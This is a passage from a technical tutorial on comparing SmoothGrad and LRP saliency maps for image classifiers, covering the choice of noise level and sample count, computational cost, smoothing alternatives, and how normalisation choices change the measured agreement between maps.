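| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.282 (0.019) |
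| ViT-B16, a vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 (0.001) | Undefined |

SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency by 27% on the small ReLU network, about 6% on ResNet-50 and less than 1% on the transformer. Mehrpanah and colleagues intend the measure mainly for comparing methods, so the differences between networks are only suggestive. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad and LRP have nearly the same gap, although SmoothGrad made the map smoother and LRP made it more speckled.

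The substitute measure has a serious weakness as a test of faithfulness, because it depends on how fine the pattern in a map is and ignores where the pattern lies. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage, but it means a gradient map moved 50 pixels left, wrapping around at the edge, would have a gap of zero. The LRP figure of 0.005 on the small network therefore shows that the LRP map was about as speckled as the gradient map, but not that the two maps highlighted the same pixels. SmoothGrad also doesn't need a substitute, because the surrogate's gradient is the SmoothGrad map itself and can be compared with the gradient map pixel by pixel.

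The best σ depends on the size of the change the user cares about. Someone studying adversarial attacks, which change a prediction through tiny alterations to an image, needs the fine fluctuations that SmoothGrad removes, but someone asking which part of a photograph supports the class "gazelle" can reasonably ignore a ripple that moves the score by at most 0.04. Smoothing at 10% also uses copies farther from the original image than the word "local" suggests. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and at this noise level almost every copy is about 39 units from the original, where one unit is the full range of a single value.

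### Alternatives to a single fixed σ

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, object to using the same σ for every pixel because noise can push very dark or very bright pixels outside the valid range of values. They drew 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet images, with σ at 20% of the range. Every image produced some out-of-range values, and 12.62% of all the noisy pixel values were out of range. They call this the inherent noise of SmoothGrad, because taking more copies doesn't reduce it.

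The AdaptGrad method gives each pixel its own σ, proportional to the distance between the pixel's value and the nearer end of the value range. At the recommended setting, σ is that distance divided by about 2.24. On a scale of 0 to 255, a mid-grey pixel gets a σ of about 57 and a pixel with the value 5 gets about 2. A pure black or white pixel gets no noise.

Zhou and colleagues found that AdaptGrad maps looked cleaner and were sparser, with importance concentrated in fewer pixels. On VGG16, a convolutional classifier, sparseness was 0.561 for AdaptGrad, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the plain gradient. They didn't test whether the highlighted pixels affected the class score more, and they acknowledge that their measures assess explanations only indirectly.

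The experiments also don't establish why AdaptGrad improves on SmoothGrad. Some of the benefit may come simply from using less noise. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, AdaptGrad's σ averages about 11% of the range, compared with 20% for SmoothGrad in the same tests. Because its noise depends on the image, AdaptGrad also blurs the class score differently for each image, so its maps for different images don't explain the same function. The out-of-range problem is real, but a reader worried about it could first try SmoothGrad at 10%.

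Another approach is to choose σ for each image or to average over many values. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) study a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging, in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. Taking a gradient amplifies the parts of the function that fluctuate rapidly as a pixel value changes, and adding noise suppresses them. Together, the two effects preserve a band of fluctuation rates, and doubling σ halves the rate at the centre of the band. Mehrpanah et al. prove that squared maps made at different noise levels can contradict each other.

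Mehrpanah and colleagues propose choosing the σ whose band best matches the classifier, or averaging the maps over a range of σ. Both rules replace the user's choice, which makes the result less arbitrary but not necessarily more faithful. One test removes the highest-ranked pixels first and records how the network's output falls (lower is better). On ImageNet, the σ chosen for each image scored 0.187, worse than the 0.157 for a fixed σ of 10%. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the chosen σ adapted better to a dataset of food photographs.

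### Smoothing the LRP map too

An LRP map can also vary between nearly identical images, so some researchers smooth both maps. In *SmoothLRP*, Raulf, Däubener and colleagues (2021) averaged VGG16's LRP maps over 50 noisy copies of an image, with σ = 0.05. On a photograph of a castle, they saw minor improvements for every LRP rule they tried, most clearly for LRP-0. This fits the algebra, since LRP-0 has all the gradient's noise and LRP-γ is already partly smooth.

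They then applied a mixture of LRP rules to the first 300 images of the ImageNet validation set and saw less background noise in almost all of them. In some images, smoothing moved the whole focus of the heatmap. When six people were surveyed on which heatmap explained the label better, they tended to prefer plain LRP where it showed more edges and detail, which smoothing often reduced. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, and a preference for clear edges isn't evidence of faithfulness.

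To repeat an experiment, a reader also needs to know what scale the value 0.05 is on. It is 5% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only about 1% if the noise is added after the usual ImageNet normalisation, where values run from about −2.12 to 2.64.

Smoothing both maps can raise their agreement even if neither becomes more faithful. Suppose each map is the sum of a shared pattern and its own unrelated fluctuation, and the pattern and both fluctuations have equal variance. The correlation between the maps is then 0.5. If smoothing leaves the shared pattern unchanged and cuts the variance of each fluctuation to a quarter, the correlation rises to 0.8. This happens whether the shared pattern reflects how the network reached its output or just traces the outlines in the photograph. If the network used some of the fine detail that smoothing removed, both maps have become less faithful.

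Heavy smoothing can also erase real differences between images. In the two-input network, the gradient is (2, 0) at input (2, 1) and (1, 1) at (1, 2), because $h_1$ is on at the first and off at the second. At σ = 3, the SmoothGrad maps are (1.35, 0.17) and (1.17, 0.35), so about four-fifths of the difference is gone.

### Running a sweep

No published rule gives the right σ for every network, so a comparison should cover a range of values. A practical sweep goes as follows.

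1. **Fix the units.** State σ as a share of the pixel range, and say whether the noise goes in before or after normalisation.
2. **Choose the levels before looking at any maps.** A reasonable set is 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30%. It includes the plain gradient and the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend.
3. **Reuse the noise.** Draw one set of random noise images and scale it to each level. Differences between levels then come from σ instead of from new random draws.
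4. **Check that the prediction survives.** At each level, record the share of noisy copies that the network still assigns to the original class, along with their average class score. SmoothGrad has to run the network on these copies anyway, so the check costs almost nothing.
5. **Compare the maps at every level.** Measure agreement with the same LRP map throughout, and measure how far each SmoothGrad map has moved from the plain gradient map.
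6. **Report the whole curve.** Show agreement and prediction survival against σ, for each image or with the spread across images.

If the network no longer classifies half the noisy copies of a gazelle image as a gazelle, the SmoothGrad map mostly describes how the gazelle score behaves on images the network misclassifies. A cut-off, such as requiring 90% of the copies to keep their predicted class, is only a convention, so the report should state it and still show the noise levels beyond it. The average gazelle score is useful to record too, because it can change a lot while the predicted class stays the same.

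Where LRP-0 equals gradient × input, its agreement with SmoothGrad × input is perfect at σ = 0 and usually falls as σ rises, which doesn't mean that either method is failing. With other LRP rules, agreement may peak at some intermediate σ, where the two kinds of smoothing look most alike. A researcher who reports only the peak agreement will overstate how well the methods agree in general.

If a comparison needs a single σ, the researcher should choose it on separate images, using a criterion that doesn't involve the LRP map. One option is the highest noise level at which at least 90% of noisy copies keep their predicted class. The results should still include the full curve, because a conclusion such as "SmoothGrad agrees better with LRP-γ than with LRP-ε" may hold at 5% noise and reverse at 20%. Each level also needs enough copies to keep random error from being mistaken for an effect of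 σ.

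## Choosing the number of noisy copies, and what they cost

Two SmoothGrad runs on the same image give slightly different maps because each run draws new noise. Averaging more noisy copies makes the difference smaller, but each copy requires another forward and backward pass through the network. LRP involves no random draws, so one run is enough.

### What each copy costs

Each noisy copy needs a forward pass to compute the class score and a backward pass to compute the gradient. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so one gradient map takes about as much as three forward passes, and a SmoothGrad map with $n$ noisy copies takes about as much as $3n$. LRP also runs one forward and one backward pass, and Samek and colleagues put its running time at about three forward passes. SmoothGrad therefore takes about $n$ times as much computation as LRP.

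A graphics processor (GPU) can process many copies at once. The copies don't affect one another, so the software can add up their class scores and get all their gradients from a single backward call. This saves time because a GPU working on one image is partly idle, but the amount of arithmetic stays the same. Batching takes more memory, since the backward pass needs the stored activations of every copy in the batch. Fifty colour images of 224 × 224 pixels take up about 30 megabytes, and their activations in a deep network take up far more.

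If memory runs out, the user can process a few copies at a time and keep a running sum of their gradients, which gives the same result up to rounding. The network has to be in inference mode. In training mode, batch normalisation rescales each copy using the statistics of the whole batch, so the copies would influence each other's gradients.

### How fast the random error shrinks

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish the expected SmoothGrad map from the average over $n$ noisy copies. The expected map depends on the noise level σ, and a larger $n$ is likely to bring a single run closer to it. If a pixel's derivative has variance $v$ across noisy copies, the average has a standard error of $\sqrt{v/n}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many copies, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

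On the two-input network at (2, 1) with σ = 1, the expected map is (1.74, 0.22). Each derivative has a variance of 0.199 across copies because $h_1$ and $h_2$ switch on and off. This variance gives the following errors.

| Copies | Standard error of each entry | As a share of 1.74 | As a share of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.141 | 8% | 63% |
| 50 | 0.063 | 4% | 28% |
| 200 | 0.032 | 2% | 14% |

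Reducing the standard error to 10% of the value takes 7 copies for $x_1$ and about 400 for $x_2$. The faint parts of a heatmap, including their signs, need more copies to stabilize than the strong parts.

The number of copies needed also depends on σ. The variance is 0.07 at σ = 0.5 and 0.42 at σ = 3, so it takes about six times as many copies to get the same error at the larger noise level. A sweep over noise levels with a fixed $n$ will usually be least precise at the highest noise levels.

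Dropping signs makes the background of a heatmap look brighter when $n$ is small. If a pixel's expected gradient is zero, its signed average scatters around zero, but the absolute value of that average is always positive, typically about 0.8 times the standard error. The background therefore fades as $n$ grows, even though the network and σ are the same.

### How many copies are enough

The usual number of noisy copies is 50. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye for different numbers of copies, using Inception at 10% noise, and saw little change above $n = 50$. They also recommend capping the largest values at about the 99th percentile before drawing a map, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest almost black. A reader can see from such a picture whether the object stands out from the background, but not whether the faint pixels are in the right order.

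Later work has mostly stayed in this range. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses about 50 copies, based on its own visual check and the original recommendation. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 20 copies at σ = 0.1.

A better way to choose $n$ is to measure repeatability, the correlation between two SmoothGrad maps of one image made with independent noise. Think of each map as the expected map plus a random error. The expected map is common to both, and the errors are unrelated. If the expected map has variance $s^2$ across pixels and each copy adds noise of variance $v$, then

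$$r_n = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + v/n} = \frac{n}{n + k}, \qquad k = \frac{v}{s^2}.$$

The ratio $k$ is the number of copies at which repeatability reaches 0.5. The correlation between one map and the expected map is $\sqrt{r_n}$, which is higher than the repeatability because only one of the two maps contains random error. For illustration, the table uses a made-up signal variance of 1 and per-copy noise variance of 25, so $k = 25$. A real network could have a much larger or smaller ratio.

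| Copies | Repeatability | Correlation with the expected map |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 475 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

With this ratio, 50 copies would leave a third of the map's variance as random error, even if the picture had stopped changing visibly.

The formula lets a user choose $n$ from a small pilot:

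1. **Pick pilot images.** Use a few dozen that are not in the main comparison, and fix σ.
2. **Make two maps of each image.** Use 50 copies per map and a different random seed for each. In a sweep, keep the same two noise sets at every σ.
3. **Process the maps as in the final comparison.** If the comparison will multiply by the image, add up the colour channels or drop signs, do that first.
4. **Correlate the two maps and solve for $k$.** From the formula, $k = n(1-r)/r$. A repeatability of 0.6 at 50 copies gives $k = 33$.
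5. **Calculate the count.** A target repeatability $r$ needs $n = k\,r/(1-r)$ copies. For a target of 0.9 and $k = 33$, that is 300.
6. **Check it.** Make two maps at the new count, and keep raising $n$ if the repeatability falls short.

The check matters because steps like taking absolute values don't fit the formula exactly. A few pixels with huge gradients can also dominate an ordinary correlation, so it's worth computing a rank correlation too. $k$ will differ from image to image, and repeatability can average 0.9 even when a group of images is at 0.5, so the number of copies should be high enough for the less repeatable images.

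Averaging the two maps gives a map made from twice as many noisy copies, which raises a repeatability of 0.67 to 0.80. The final report can use this combined map and state its repeatability.

A repeatability target of 0.9 is reasonable for a comparison with LRP, because low repeatability lowers the measured agreement, but no single threshold is correct. Adding more images doesn't fix the problem, since random error lowers the agreement on every image. Fewer copies are enough if the only question is whether the highlighted region covers the gazelle or the grass.

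### A guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality

Binder and colleagues approach the same problem from the other end, by asking how many copies would guarantee a given accuracy. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent values. Suppose that the value at one pixel always falls in an interval of width $w$. The probability that the average of $n$ copies misses its expectation by at least $t$ is then at most $2\exp(-2nt^2/w^2)$. To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to take

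$$n = \frac{w^2}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For a range of 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound gives 185 copies. Doubling the range quadruples the count, so the bound is more useful the narrower the range one can prove.

For gradients, the range they derive is a product of the sizes (norms) of the weights in every layer, because the chain rule multiplies the weights along each path. Doubling the weights into $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the two-input network doubles the gradient from (2, 0) to (4, 0). LRP-β divides each contribution by a sum of contributions of the same sign, so the doubling cancels. With β = 0, $x_1$ gets three quarters of the relevance and $x_2$ gets one quarter, whatever the overall scale of the weights. Binder and colleagues prove that the range for LRP-β is at most 1 for β = 0 and at most $2^{L-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{L-1}$ for β > 0 in a network of $L$ layers,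 so neither limit depends on the weights.

For β = 1 and ten layers, however, the second limit is 786,432, and Hoeffding's inequality would then require over 100 trillion copies. The limit is therefore not useful at β = 1, even though it doesn't depend on the weights. It is also clearly loose, because at ten layers it jumps from 1 at β = 0 to 512 at any β just above 0, although the maps change only slightly.

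The scale of LRP values also depends on the relevance that starts the backward pass. Binder and colleagues start with a relevance of 1, so their LRP values are shares of the score. An LRP map that starts from the class score has a range proportional to that score, which grows with the weights.

Even in the favourable case, β = 0, the guarantee gives little information about single pixels. The shares in the map add up to at most 1, so in an image of 224 × 224 pixels the average share is at most 0.00002. The guaranteed error of 0.1 is about 5,000 times as large. An all-zero map would be within 0.1 of the truth at all but at most ten pixels. Guaranteeing an error no larger than the average share would take more than four billion copies. The 95% also applies to only one pixel at a time. Extending it to all 50,176 pixels at once, with an error of 0.1, raises the number of copies from 185 to 726.

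Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it uses only the range of the values, not how much they vary within it. A pilot run measures that variation, so it is a better guide to $n$.

### How fast the averages settle in practice

Binder and colleagues also measured convergence on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2-S, and a transformer, Swin-V2-Tiny. For each image, they made two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies, averaged the maps within each set and measured the distance between the two averages. In one version they added Gaussian noise with σ = 1, which is about 21% of the pixel range if added after the usual ImageNet normalisation. In the other, they randomly changed brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

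Their LRP results are for SmoothLRP, which averages maps over altered copies of the input, because a single LRP map has no sampling error. The table gives the median distance for gradient × input divided by the median distance for LRP, using 50 copies with Gaussian noise. A value above 1 means LRP converged faster. The first figure is calculated after scaling every averaged map to the same length, and the figure in brackets uses the unscaled maps.

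| Network | LRP-β, β = 0 | LRP-β, β = 1 | LRP-γ, γ = 1,000 | LRP-γ, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 7.7 (1,461) | 3.0 (447) | 7.7 (1,363) | 7.6 (904) |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 (338) | 2.9 (52) | 6.6 (322) | 6.3 (281) |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 7.4 (11,557) | 3.2 (1,575) | 0.7 (821) | 0.6 (533) |

The very large ratios in brackets mostly reflect scale. Gradient maps contain larger numbers than maps of shares, and multiplying a map by 1,000 multiplies its random error by 1,000 without changing how its pixels rank. Binder and colleagues recognise this problem, so they added the scaled version. The scaled ratios are the right ones for comparing heatmaps.

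They probably still overstate the advantage of β = 0. Scaling to equal length doesn't subtract the map's average, and a map with no negative values has a positive average that every copy shares. For maps of pure random noise with 50 copies, the distance between two scaled averages is about 1.41 if the values average zero, but only about 0.20 if they are never negative and have a standard deviation equal to their mean. An ordinary correlation subtracts the average, so it would be near zero in both cases.

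Comparisons between maps with the same kind of signs are fairer. Gradient × input and LRP-β with β = 1 both have positive and negative values, and the ratio between them is about 3. Binder and colleagues also averaged squared gradients, which are never negative, and the ratios against LRP-β with β = 0 were 2.6 on ResNet-50, 4.0 on EfficientNet and 4.1 on Swin. Even with a ratio of 3, the gradient average would need at least nine times as many copies to reach the same error, because error falls with the square root of $n$.

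On the transformer, the result for LRP-γ was the opposite, and gradient × input settled faster at both values of γ. Binder and colleagues found that γ = 100 was often too small and left some images with very large distances. Their guarantee for LRP-γ requires γ to be large relative to the balance of negative and positive contributions at every neuron, and they didn't check whether this condition held.

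The choice of rule shouldn't rest on convergence alone. In a supplement, Binder and colleagues report that faithfulness on these three networks, measured with a deletion test, gets worse when β is too high or γ too low. Giving SmoothGrad and SmoothLRP 50 copies each doesn't make them equally precise, so a comparison should check the repeatability of both.

### Running times

Samek and colleagues compared the speed of LRP with that of integrated gradients and occlusion. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one. They used five paths of five steps, or 25 gradient evaluations per explanation. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in the score. The team ran all three methods in PyTorch on a GPU, in batches of up to 16 images, and measured speed in explanations per second.

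| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 204.1 | 188.7 |
| Integrated gradients, 25 evaluations | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Occlusion | 2.4 | 4.0 |

LRP was 35 times as fast as integrated gradients on VGG-16 and 22 times as fast on ResNet-50. The simple model of computing time predicts a factor of 25, which roughly matches these measurements. Samek, Montavon and Müller had also helped to introduce LRP, so the match gives some reassurance about possible bias.

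SmoothGrad was not timed, but like integrated gradients it evaluates the gradient many times per image, so we can estimate its speed. On VGG-16, integrated gradients produced 5.8 explanations per second with 25 evaluations each, or 145 gradients per second. At that rate, SmoothGrad with $n = 50$ would produce about 2.9 maps per second. Explaining the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take about 4.8 hours, compared with 4 minutes for LRP. With 300 copies per image, it would take more than a day.

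Comparing several noise levels takes even more compute. For example, making two independent maps of 50 copies each at seven nonzero levels requires 700 gradients per image, plus one for the plain gradient map. At 145 gradients per second, 1,000 images would take about 80 minutes, which is still manageable.

The timings date from 2021, and a current GPU would run all of these methods much faster. The ratio between their running times should change less, because it depends mainly on the number of passes. It can still shift if one method has better-optimised software, and many LRP implementations run custom code at each layer.

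### Smoothing without sampling

*Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) proposes SmoothDiff, a method that avoids the noisy copies altogether. A network's gradient is a product of Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives of each layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. SmoothGrad estimates the average of the whole product by sampling, while SmoothDiff splits the average up across the network and targets only the nonlinear layers that make the gradient jump. A convolution has the same Jacobian for every input, so it needs no averaging.

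In the two-input network, replacing each neuron's on-off switch with its probability of being on gives the expected SmoothGrad map in one backward pass, with no random error.

With more than one hidden layer, multiplying the averages is no longer exact, because the switches in different layers depend on each other. For example, a network with a single input $x$ could have $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$. At $x = 0$ with σ = 1, the gradient of $b$ is 1 when the noisy input exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.159. The first neuron is on half the time and the second is on 15.9% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.079, half the correct answer, because the first neuron is always on when the second is. Any method that replaces sampling with layer-by-layer averages must account for this dependence or accept some error.

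*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* uses a related method, the soft pullback. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and, in the backward pass, replaces each ReLU's on/off switch with the probability that the neuron would be on under Gaussian noise. This approximates an average over nearby images if the neurons' inputs vary independently, an assumption the paper states explicitly. The assumption is less plausible for transformers, so the method softens only the hard switches, such as ReLU and max-pooling. Across three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing gradients with pullbacks improved scores in 46 of 60 comparisons on measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation. Those results cover several explanation methods and don't establish that a soft pullback matches SmoothGrad's average.

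Hill and colleagues claim a speed-up of over two orders of magnitude. SmoothDiff presumably takes at least as much compute as one ordinary gradient, so by the cost model it can be at most about $n$ times as fast as SmoothGrad. A speed-up above 100 therefore implies that they compared it with SmoothGrad using more than 100 copies. With the usual 50 copies, SmoothDiff should be at most about 50 times as fast, which would still put its compute close to LRP's.

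Before using SmoothDiff in a comparison, researchers can test it on a few images by making a SmoothGrad map with several thousand copies, measuring its repeatability $r$, and correlating it with the SmoothDiff map. A perfect approximation should reach a correlation of about $\sqrt{r}$. If $r$ is 0.99 and the correlation is only 0.90, the shortfall comes mostly from the approximation. The test is worth repeating at each σ, because more noise makes more neurons switch.

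### Blurring the finished map

Blurring the heatmap itself is a much simpler way to remove speckle. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compares Gaussian blurring with averaging over noisy copies, using maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input. One test places images of different classes in a grid and measures how much of the attribution lands in the cell that contains the target class. Blurring did significantly better than noise averaging on this test, except for gradient × input on ResNet-18, where it didn't help. The paper gives that network's batch normalisation layers as the likely reason.

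Blurring did worse on a second test, in which the network has no connection between the target's score and the other cells, so any attribution to those cells is certainly wrong. The blur spread some attribution across the cell borders, which lowered the scores. Noise averaging doesn't spread values this way.

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's gradient over many nearby images, while blurring averages the gradients of nearby pixels in one image. If the random error is independent between neighbouring pixels, blurring over a 7 × 7 square reduces its variance by the same factor as averaging 49 noisy copies, with almost no extra computation. But blurring lowers the resolution, and positive and negative values on either side of an edge can cancel. It can replace SmoothGrad for questions about regions, but is a poor substitute for questions about individual pixels.

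Blurring the SmoothGrad map can also reduce the number of copies needed. In the example with $k = 25$, ten copies gave a repeatability of 0.29. If the underlying pattern is constant within each 7 × 7 square and the errors are independent, averaging within each square raises it to 0.95. In practice, errors in neighbouring pixels are likely to be correlated, so the gain will be smaller, but a pilot run can measure it. The LRP map needs the same blur before the two maps are compared.

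### What LRP costs instead

LRP takes less computing time than SmoothGrad but more work to set up. SmoothGrad needs only the gradient, which standard software computes for almost any network. For LRP, as Samek and colleagues explain, the network must be a recognisable sequence of standard layers or be converted into one. The software must then apply a rule at each layer. Recurrent networks and attention layers need their own rules, and Binder and colleagues merged batch normalisation into neighbouring layers before applying LRP.

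Mistakes are also harder to notice, because a wrong rule in one layer usually still produces a plausible heatmap, whereas automatic differentiation has been tested for years. Comparing gradient × input with LRP-0 applied in every layer catches some errors in ReLU networks, but it can't confirm that the other rules are correct. Choosing the rules takes further runs, although each setting needs only one pass per image.

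The number of images determines whether computing time or the work of writing LRP rules matters more. At the estimated speed for VGG-16, 50-copy SmoothGrad maps of 100 images take about half a minute, so it would make little sense to spend days writing LRP rules for a new architecture just to save computing time. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, 50-copy SmoothGrad would take about five days and LRP under two hours.

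## Putting the maps on one scale and measuring agreement

SmoothGrad and LRP maps are in different units, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 24 said that raw values from different methods are not directly comparable. Most cared instead about whether two explanations have the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. To measure this on heatmaps, a researcher has to process both maps first, and each processing choice can raise or lower the agreement even though the network stays the same.

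### When a difference counts as disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods define importance in the same way, for example with the same reference point and the same set of nearby inputs. Otherwise the disagreement reflects the different definitions. Read strictly, this would rule out almost any comparison of SmoothGrad and LRP, because SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image and LRP uses only the image itself. A more practical reading is that two maps must measure the same kind of quantity before a disagreement between them is meaningful.

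By that standard, LRP should be compared with SmoothGrad × input. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, put these two in one group and plain SmoothGrad in another. They trained a ReLU network on data in which the outcome was $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, and $X_2$ averaged 2. SmoothGrad gave $X_2$ a value close to its slope of 1 in every case. Gradient × input gave it values that varied with $X_2$ and would average 2 if the network fit perfectly. Koenen and Wright argue that most of the disagreement reported between methods comes from differences like this rather than from differences in quality. Their data were tabular, but the same distinction applies to pixels.

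Comparing plain SmoothGrad with LRP is still a valid way to check whether the pixels the score is most sensitive to are also the ones that contribute most to it. A low correlation means that they are not.

### Preparing the two maps

The steps go in this order:

1. Use the same network, preprocessed image and class score for both maps.
2. Decide whether to multiply SmoothGrad by the input.
3. Combine the colour channels the same way in both maps.
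4. Keep the signs in both maps, or drop them in both.
5. Cap extreme values at the same percentile in both maps.
6. Choose whether to compare pixels or patches.
7. Measure the agreement, rescaling the maps only if the measure needs it.

Two made-up maps of eight pixels help to show how much these choices matter:

- **SmoothGrad:** (9, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2, 1, 0)
- **LRP:** (8, 9, 2, 6, 1, 3, 0, 4)

Their Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none, is 0.69.

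Computing the two maps from different scores usually causes false disagreement. A common mistake is to start LRP from the logit but use the gradient of the softmax probability for SmoothGrad. That gradient also depends on the scores of all the other classes, so the SmoothGrad map partly reflects evidence against them.

The researcher has to multiply SmoothGrad by the image as the network receives it, after normalisation. A dark pixel with a red value of 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1 becomes about −1.7 after the usual ImageNet normalisation. Multiplying by the raw image instead creates false disagreement, because the product can then have the opposite sign to LRP at every dark pixel.

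The LRP map should not be multiplied by the image, because the input is already a factor in it. Valle, Pimentel and Veloso (2020), in *Assessing the Reliability of Visual Explanations of Deep Models with Adversarial Perturbations*, compared six methods on VGG-16, including SmoothGrad with $n = 100$ and σ = 0.2 and LRP-ε with ε = 1. For every method they capped the values at the 99th percentile, multiplied by the image, added up the colour channels and scaled the result to between 0 and 1, which put the image into the LRP map twice. Valle and colleagues remark that their maps look similar although each one focuses on different parts of the same region, but some of that similarity may come from the image.

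**Colour channels.** The result can depend on whether the gradient is multiplied by the input before or after the channels are added up. For example, a pure red pixel might have the value (1, 0, 0) and the gradient (0.5, −0.5, 0). Multiplying first and then adding gives 0.5. Adding up the gradient first and then multiplying by the pixel's grey value gives 0. Valle and colleagues used the first order in their main comparison and the second in a later illustration. Multiplying first makes sense for contributions, since LRP's shares are also meant to be added. Some gradient maps show the largest absolute value among the three channels. Comparing such a map with a summed LRP map creates false disagreement wherever the channels have opposite signs.

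Dropping the signs often creates false agreement between heatmaps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Inception v3 with random ones, starting from the top layers, and compared each gradient × input map with the original. The rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers if they kept the signs, but without signs the maps still ranked the pixels similarly and the outline of a bird remained visible.

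The shared image explains much of this. Suppose the pixel values and two gradient maps are independent sets of normally distributed numbers with mean zero. If we multiply each gradient map by the image, the signed products have a correlation of 0, but their absolute values have a correlation of 0.39. Because the gradient maps are independent, all of this agreement comes from the image.

Pixels with the value 0 make the problem worse. In an image of a handwritten digit where 80% of the pixels are 0, both products are 0 across the background. If the researcher drops the signs, the rank correlation over the whole image is 0.98 even when the maps are unrelated on the digit. Excluding the zero-valued pixels removes this effect.

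*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes absolute values and then normalises the maps before comparing its LRP results with gradient and SmoothGrad maps. This is reasonable for locating strong responses but can't show whether the methods agree about evidence for and against an output. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) keeps only the positive part of LRP to focus on evidence for the predicted class. The matching choice for SmoothGrad × input is also the positive part, because absolute values would count evidence against the class as evidence for it. The same applies to comparisons with LRP-β when β = 0.

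**Extreme values.** One pixel can determine the Pearson correlation. If the first pixel in the example were ten times as large in both maps (90 and 80), the correlation would rise from 0.69 to 0.996. If the SmoothGrad map had its 90 at the first pixel and the LRP map had a 90 at the second, the correlation would fall to −0.03. Capping limits both effects. In signed maps, the cap should limit the size of each value and keep its sign. Valle and colleagues' rule caps only the top end, so it would leave a large negative value unchanged.

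Capping a 224 × 224 heatmap at the 99th percentile gives the top 500 or so pixels the same value. Their order is lost, so any comparison of the top 100 pixels has to use the uncapped maps.

Two maps can trace the same edge one pixel apart, which looks like disagreement in a pixel-by-pixel comparison even though a viewer would hardly notice it. Summing the values in small patches fixes this, but it can also hide real differences. In the example, summing neighbouring pairs gives (16, 11, 5, 1) for SmoothGrad and (17, 8, 4, 4) for LRP, and raises the correlation from 0.69 to 0.92.

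*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* compares maps on a 16 × 16 grid, so each patch of a 224 × 224 image is 14 pixels wide. Patches of this size can separate a gazelle from the grass but not its eye from its cheek. The right patch size depends on which distinction the user needs, and it's best to report the pixel result beside the patch result. Some methods, such as Grad-CAM, produce coarse maps to begin with. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) suggests that smoothness may help explain why Grad-CAM agreed better in the paper's tests than a noisier method did.

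Correlations, ranks and top-pixel lists stay the same when a map is multiplied by a positive constant, so they need no rescaling, but other measures do. Adebayo and colleagues scale each map to between −1 and 1, which can preserve the signs if zero stays at zero. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a common alternative, which divides each map by its total so that the values sum to one. This works badly for signed maps. A map of (3, −2.9) sums to 0.1, so it would become (30, −29), and a map with a negative total would have all its signs reversed.

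A map that sums to one also has tiny values, so the mean squared difference between two unrelated maps of 224 × 224 pixels could easily be less than a billionth, which a reader might mistake for near-perfect agreement. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) also turns maps into probability distributions before comparing them, and stresses that this conversion determines which properties of the maps survive.

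### What each measure captures and misses

For two maps $A$ and $B$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (A_i - \bar A)(B_i - \bar B)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \bar A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (B_i - \bar B)^2}},$$

where $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the maps' averages. The Spearman rank correlation is the same formula applied to the pixels' ranks. Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ strongest pixels of one map that are also among the $k$ strongest of the other. Intersection over union divides the number of pixels in both top sets by the number in at least one of them. Sign agreement, as Krishna and colleagues define it, counts only the shared top pixels that have the same sign, and divides by $k$.

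The table shows these measures for the eight-pixel maps, along with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure from image comparison. The chance values are the averages expected for unrelated maps.

| Measure | Value | By chance | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.69 | 0 | The bulk of the map, if a few pixels are extreme |
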